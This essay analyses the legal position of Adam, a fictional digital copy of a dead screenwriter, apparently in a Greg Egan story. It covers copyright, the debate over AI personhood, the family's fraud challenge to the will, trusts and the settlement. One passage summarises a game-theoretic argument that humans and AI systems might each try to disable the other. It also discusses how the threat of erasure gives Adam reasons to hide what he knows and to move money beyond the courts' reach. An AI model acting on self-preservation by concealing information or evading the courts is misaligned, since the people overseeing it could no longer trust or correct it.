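Tony Rost, who directs The Harder Problem, objects to the permanence of these laws. In *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), he accepts that no current system is a strong candidate for consciousness but notes that none of the laws has an expiry date or a procedure for scientific review. He proposes that legislators should have to renew them after ten years. Adam is the sort of case he has in mind, because if these laws survive until the middle of the century, they will apply to side-loads, which few of the people who voted for them can have considered.

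### Who would own Adam's scripts

Under present US law, Adam could not own what he wrote, because copyright requires a human author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture because the computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his machine as its author. The judges relied on the wording of the Copyright Act, under which, for example, copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus seventy years and some of the author's rights can pass to a surviving spouse or children. Adam has no natural lifespan, and the husband he mourns was married to the man Adam was copied from.

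Anyone could therefore film a script that Adam wrote alone, and they would not have to pay him. A human co-writer could claim copyright in their own contribution, but not in Adam's. If Adam unknowingly repeated pages from one of Morris's abandoned drafts, the rights in those pages would belong to Morris's estate or to a studio. Adam could still sell a script that nobody else had seen, since a studio might pay to be first, but he could not sue if the studio didn't pay.

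In Egan's Hollywood, the studios' bots write the new shows, so either this rule has changed by then or the studios profit from scripts that nobody owns. Morris had less protection than he seems to have believed. Copyright covers how a writer expresses an idea, not the idea itself, so a lawsuit over the premise of *Sadlands* would probably have failed even if he could have afforded one.

### The arguments over personhood

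Academics raised Claggett's worry about people hiding behind machines before he did. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against AI personhood in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017), after the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might one day become "electronic persons". They agree that the law could create such persons, since it already treats companies as persons, but they think it would invite abuse. A manufacturer could let the robot take the blame for an accident, and the victim would be left to sue a machine with no money. The robot might also violate people's rights, and nobody would have an effective way to hold it to account.

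The first objection applies well to Adam. Suppose a fault in his body made him crush somebody's hand. If he were a person and solely liable, the victim could collect only from his small fund, and Loadstone would escape liability. But Morris's lawyers have already used companies to create much the same protection without making Adam a person. A ban on AI personhood would not remove that protection, so the parts of Ohio's bill that deal with shell companies are more relevant. The second objection is weaker in his case. Adam dreads being switched off, needs money and has a conscience, so the law could influence him in the ways it influences other people.

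*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes a different case against personhood. It argues that human-like rights require a consciousness that can ground them, and that current neural networks probably have none. It adds that even a conscious AI would have the wrong kind of consciousness for personhood, and that this problem is growing as leading systems come to resemble swarms. Adam is an awkward case for this argument because he has one body, one continuous history and a strong wish to keep both. But his daily backups weaken this objection, because Loadstone could presumably run several Adams at once, and a court would then have to decide which one owned the house.

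Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein take the other side in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), and their argument does not depend on whether AI is conscious. They model the relationship between humans and capable AI systems with conflicting goals as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side can leave the other in peace or try to disable it. Attacking is safer whatever the other side does, so both attack, although both would have preferred peace. A promise not to switch the AI off does not help much, because the AI has little reason to believe it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. Each side could then expect gains from years of trade that it would lose by attacking.

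Adam's conduct partly supports this. Because he has no lawful way to get what he needs, he thinks about moving his money beyond the reach of the courts, and he pays Sandra cash for smuggled software. The threat of erasure also gives him a reason to hide what he knows about Colman. But he decides he would stay silent even without that threat, out of concern for Colman's relatives, so a change in the law might not have made him talk.

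The larger problem is that Salib and Goldstein's case depends on AIs being dangerous. An AI that could do serious harm has something to bargain with, but Adam has no wish to harm anyone and little power to do it. Their argument therefore gives the least reason to help a harmless copy like him. The better argument for giving Adam rights is that he has plans and attachments that other people can wreck. Contract and property rights would not be enough to protect these, because a company could still own him.

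### How people treat him

Adam cannot tell whether Gina thinks of him as a person. She fidgets through his complaint about the bill as if humouring him, and he suspects that she took the call only because Morris's contract with the firm required it. Her opinion would make little difference, since she does not take instructions from him. Adjani looks at him with real sympathy while explaining that, for administrative purposes, he doesn't exist.

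Patrick Auster treats Adam as Morris, and even resents that Adam has forgotten him. He also asks whether the side-loads are working together to improve their legal position. Adam says they probably should be, but he has never been in touch with any of the others. Auster's question may be the most practical suggestion anyone makes to Adam, because a change in the law would help him in ways that one person's goodwill cannot.

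Sandra's kindness is partly her job, and she earns overtime for the trip to San Salvador. But she waits outside while he undresses, and she tells strangers in a bar that her friend could drink any of them under the table. She refuses to photograph him in pieces, both because she could lose her job and because she thinks the rule is a good one. She takes a risk for him by giving him Stitcher, which gives him a chance at memories that no court would have helped him recover.

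Beatriz accepts Adam without asking for proof, but she seems to accept him as Morris. She tells him that he would have been welcome at her wedding, and he apologises for not having come. She also tells him that Carlos had passed Morris off to Adelina as a rich friend who was lending the money for her treatment. Beatriz says Adelina would not have refused Morris's help if she had thought of him as family. Private recognition would have had a practical effect there, because the help needed only Adelina's consent.

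Adam's legal position is worse than an undocumented immigrant's, though at the end of the story he thinks of himself as one more undocumented person trying to make it in the United States. American law counts undocumented immigrants as persons, so they can own property and sue, and the Constitution entitles them to due process. If a court ordered Loadstone, Sandra's employer, to erase Adam, the company would have to obey. Neither Sandra nor Beatriz owns him, so neither could easily ask a judge to stop the erasure.

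## The contested inheritance

As far as Adam knows, Morris left him everything. Because Adam cannot legally inherit, Morris made a will that leaves the estate in trust, had a law firm create the ownerless companies, and gave the firm instructions to carry out after his death.

Egan doesn't set out exactly how the trust and the companies fit together. Gina mentions trustees, beneficiaries of the trust and officers of the companies. Adam cannot legally be a beneficiary, so the trustees probably hold the money for the companies, which spend it on him. This would satisfy a basic rule of trust law. Under the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that the Kansas Judicial Council has published with comments, a trust needs a definite beneficiary unless it is for charity, an animal or some other lawful purpose. The rule exists largely so that somebody can take a dishonest trustee to court. A company can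 do that, but only if the people running it decide to, and Adam's companies are run by figureheads who get part of their income from the arrangement.

### The fraud claim

The family contests the will, arguing that the trustees and beneficiaries misled and defrauded Morris. Since nobody can sue Adam, the family accuses Gina's firm, various officers of the companies, and Loadstone. It says Loadstone made false claims to sell Morris the technology and is still committing fraud over the services promised in its maintenance contract.

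The story is set in Los Angeles, so California law would probably apply. Kanin's *Will Contests* (2024) lists fraud among the grounds for challenging a will there and notes that the challenger has to prove it. In *Rivenburg v. Ciliberti* (November 2023), the Oklahoma Supreme Court listed more exactly what a challenger must prove. Somebody who benefits from the will, or somebody acting for them, must have told the person making it something false before they signed. The speaker must have known it was false and meant it to affect the will, and it must have done so.

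In that case Velda Mae Rivenburg, a woman in her eighties, had cut her son's share because she believed he wanted to have her declared incompetent and sell everything. Several witnesses traced the rumour to her daughter, who gained from the new will and denied spreading it. The court decided that the son's evidence was strong enough that the daughter had to answer it. Both sides agreed that Rivenburg had been of sound mind. When Gerald says that Morris would have had to be senile to accept Adam, and Adam replies that he wasn't senile, they are arguing about mental capacity, which is a separate ground from deception because a person of sound mind can still believe a lie.

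The claim about Loadstone's sales pitch fits these rules fairly well. Loadstone benefits from the will, at least indirectly, because the estate pays for Adam's maintenance. Morris would hardly have left a fortune to a copy he thought worthless. The family would still have to find a false statement and show that somebody at Loadstone knew it was false.

The maintenance claim is much weaker, because bad service after Morris's death could not have caused him to make the will. At most it might suggest that Loadstone never meant to keep its promises. Adam protests that he is happy with the contract, because Sandra came to his house and fixed his numb earlobe the day he reported it. Corbin tells him impatiently that this is not the point. Adam's happiness may be irrelevant, but a record of prompt repairs would help the defence.

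### Why a nephew can sue

Kanin explains that only people with a financial interest can contest a will in California. Ryan has one because he would inherit if Morris had left no valid will. Morris's husband, brother and sisters died before him, and Egan mentions no children. Under California's *Probate Code section 6402*, when there is no surviving spouse, child or parent, the estate goes to the descendants of the dead person's parents, in this case Morris's nephews and any nieces. Gerald would get nothing directly while his father was alive.

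By winning, Ryan might have lost part of the house. Another section of the code, which FindLaw reproduces, applies when someone with no surviving spouse or children dies within fifteen years of losing a spouse. The late spouse's share of their real estate then goes to the late spouse's relatives. Carlos died almost ten years before Morris. If they had owned the house as a married couple, half of it could have gone to the children of Carlos's sister Adelina, including Beatriz.

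Morris told Adam he had done his best to stop the family from coming after the money. One common deterrent, which Kanin describes, is a no-contest clause, under which anyone who challenges the will without good reason and loses can also lose whatever the will gave them. The clause deters only people who inherit something under the will, and Morris seems to have left his relatives nothing. If he had left Ryan the house on that condition, Ryan would have had to risk losing it to sue.

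### The "sixty percent" argument

Gerald states the family's case most bluntly outside the funeral, when he calls Adam "Mr. Sixty Percent". If Adam is a poor copy, the family argues, then the people who sold Morris the copy cheated him.

The second step doesn't follow from the first. A disappointing product is a fraud only if the seller knowingly promised something better, and Egan never reveals what Loadstone promised. If its salespeople had told Morris to expect about sixty per cent, Gerald's figure would show they were honest.

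Adam's reply that by some metrics he is at least seventy per cent gives him only limited support, because he says only that he has been "assured" of the figure, probably by Loadstone, which is one of the accused. His reply also shows that there is no single measure. Turchin's real sideload did far better on facts than on style, so two honest experts could give a court very different numbers for the same copy.

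His better answer is that Morris talked with him at least a dozen times and never chose to switch him off. Even if Loadstone had exaggerated beforehand, Morris had then seen the result for himself and left the will as it was. But those talks could not show either of them that Adam would fail as a writer. If Loadstone had falsely assured Morris that his talent would carry over, Morris could have enjoyed every talk and died still deceived.

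Gerald finds another weakness. He asks whether Morris's reason for thinking Adam worth the trouble is in the thirty per cent of Morris's mind that Adam doesn't have, and Adam admits that it could be.

The Loadstone bills strengthen the case for the will. They include a charge for targeted occlusions, which shows that Morris knew the copy would be incomplete and chose some of what it would lack. The family could not fairly treat those gaps as proof that Loadstone cheated him. Even the missing talent may result from his order.

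The bills don't clear Loadstone completely, because nobody can recover the details of the order. A court could not separate what Morris removed from what Loadstone failed to copy. Since the family has to prove its case, this uncertainty hurts the family more than the company. But using the bills in court would also have been dangerous, because any competent lawyer for the family would have asked what Morris was anxious to leave out, and the answer leads to Nathan Colman's murder. Egan doesn't mention this risk, but it would have given Adam a good reason to keep the case from reaching a hearing.

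### The cost of defending the will

Adam has a more immediate reason to settle. The firm bills sixty thousand dollars for one week, which Gina calls quite modest for a case of this complexity. When she first tells Adam about the challenge, the first hearings are seven months away. At that weekly rate, the firm would charge about $1.8 million over those thirty or so weeks, before a judge heard anything. The family hopes for "a few million dollars". The fees would take sixty per cent of an estate worth $3 million, or more than a third of one worth $5 million. Egan gives only one week's figure, so the total could be much lower if other weeks were quieter, or higher if the case went to trial.

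Gina's firm has a serious conflict of interest. It is defending itself against an accusation of fraud, apparently with money that Morris meant for Adam. It charges by the hour, so it earns more from a long case, and it may want to clear its name even if a quick settlement would suit Adam better. Adam cannot dismiss it. He wonders whether a director of one of the companies would have a duty to step in if the lawyers spent too freely. But the family is accusing the companies' officers too, which gives those officers their own reasons to want an expensive defence.

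None of this proves that the firm is overcharging. Its hourly rate has not changed since it worked for Morris, but lawyers can also run up a bill by working more hours, and Morris's old invoices cannot show whether the new hours were necessary.

Trust law limits such spending. Under Oklahoma's trust code, trustees may incur only costs that are reasonable in relation to the trust's property, its purposes and their own skills (Oklahoma Bar Journal, 2026). Someone with the right to complain could therefore challenge a defence that consumed half the estate, but Morris does not seem to have given that right to anyone independent of the firm.

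### Trusts for pets and purposes

Under the older common law, a trust for an animal was unenforceable because nobody had the authority to hold the trustee to it. Section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code made such trusts enforceable. In the version the Kansas Legislature enacted as *Trust for care of animal* (2002), the owner can name a person to enforce the trust. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask a court to appoint someone if the owner did not, or to remove the person the owner chose.

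Thirty-six states and other jurisdictions had adopted some version of the code by 2022, according to the ACTEC Foundation's *The Uniform Trust Code Turns 25*. Oklahoma followed with a modified version in November 2025, according to Swain's *What Trustees Need To Know About Oklahoma's New Trust Code*.

California's pet-trust law, *Trusts for care of animals*, has been in its present form since 2008. It lets animal charities inspect the pet, its home and the trust's books, but Adam has no comparable right.

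Adam is not an animal, so section 409 of the code would suit him better. It covers trusts for other lawful noncharitable purposes, which could presumably include keeping a particular machine running. Pennsylvania's version, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, also lets the person making the trust name someone to enforce it. Morris could have named Beatriz, who could then have gone to court over the sixty-thousand-dollar bill.

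One drawback of a purpose trust for Adam would have been that nobody could enforce it for more than 21 years. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Noncharitable trust without ascertainable beneficiary*, the trust then ends and the trustees distribute whatever is left, starting with anyone the trust names. The California Legislature's *Probate Code section 15211* applies the same limit to trusts for noncharitable corporations, which probably describes the companies that own Adam. Unless Morris's lawyers chose the law of a more permissive state, his arrangement could end after 21 years, and Adam's body might last far longer.

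The other drawback is that a court can release money the trust's purpose doesn't need. Unless the trust directs otherwise, the surplus generally goes to the heirs or to whoever benefits under the rest of the will. Adam's upkeep requires only a small part of Morris's money, so Ryan might have won most of the estate without proving that anybody had lied to his uncle.

### Trusts for frozen people

The closest real parallel to Morris's plan comes from people who pay to have their bodies frozen in the hope that future doctors will revive them. Some put money in a "revival trust" to support themselves when they wake. Greenleaf Trust, a wealth management company, says these trusts also cover people who hope to return through "mind files", or stored records of their minds.

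Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* (2024) describes how two estate lawyers handle the missing beneficiary. Mark House, who has worked with about 100 such clients, treats the revived person as legally a new person and makes that person the only beneficiary. Peggy Hoyt thinks the revived person would be the same person. She often has the trust pay relatives or the freezing facility in the meantime, so that it always has an active beneficiary. House requires clients to put in at least $500,000 so that fees don't drain the trust. At the only known rate for Gina's firm, its fees would use up that amount in a little over eight weeks.

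The lawyers also plan for disputes over whether a revival has worked. House names a "trust protector" with the power to decide. Hoyt makes her clients write down what they would count as revival. Some insist on having all their memories, while others would accept a clone or a brain uploaded to a computer. A statement like this could have been Morris's best protection against the "sixty percent" argument. If he had written that he knew his copy would have large gaps and wanted it to inherit anyway, his family would have struggled to present those gaps as evidence of fraud.

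The law professor Thomas Simmons has proposed a purpose trust that could also sue the freezing company if it mishandled the body. According to Gerry Beyer's 2020 review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Simmons would appoint an "enforcer" to keep the trustee honest. Simmons recommends setting up the trust in South Dakota or the Cayman Islands, which have abolished the rules that would prevent it. The trust is meant to supervise the company, but in Adam's case the family has accused the trustees and Loadstone together, which gives the trustees a reason to defend Loadstone instead.

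All these plans assume that the person who wakes will be able to take the money. A revived human presumably could. Adam is already awake but still cannot own anything, so his trustees can never hand the estate over to him.

### The settlement

Adam ends the dispute by going around his lawyers and talking to Ryan directly. He shames Ryan into taking the house for the family and letting most of the money go to the hospital in San Salvador, which leaves Gina livid. Adam keeps just enough to pay for Loadstone's maintenance contract, his licence to walk in public and the stipends of the companies' figureheads.

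Adam cannot make a binding contract, so somebody with legal authority, presumably the trustees, must have signed the deal. Egan leaves out both this step and the conversation with Ryan, but Ryan had clear reasons to accept. He faced a difficult fraud case and presumably had lawyers to pay. The deal gave his side the whole house, and holding out for more would have meant taking money from a hospital. Adam had also judged at the funeral that nobody in the family was a monster, so he had some reason to expect that shame would work.

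The choice of hospital goes back to a joke. Adam remembers suggesting to Carlos that they both train as doctors and open a free clinic in San Salvador, "when we're rich". He remembers this just after discovering the targeted occlusions, while wondering what he could do with his life if he cannot write. He dismisses the idea because he doubts he could learn to do much more than empty bedpans, but with Morris's money he can pay other people to do the work.

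The gift is also a response to the death of Adelina, whose cancer treatment Carlos and Morris had struggled to pay for. Auster thought that another forty thousand dollars might have bought her more time, or even a cure. More than thirty years later, Gina's firm billed one and a half times that amount, unadjusted for inflation, for one week's work. Adelina's granddaughter Pilar had started work at a hospital six months before Adam visited the family in San Salvador, but Egan doesn't say whether that hospital receives the money.
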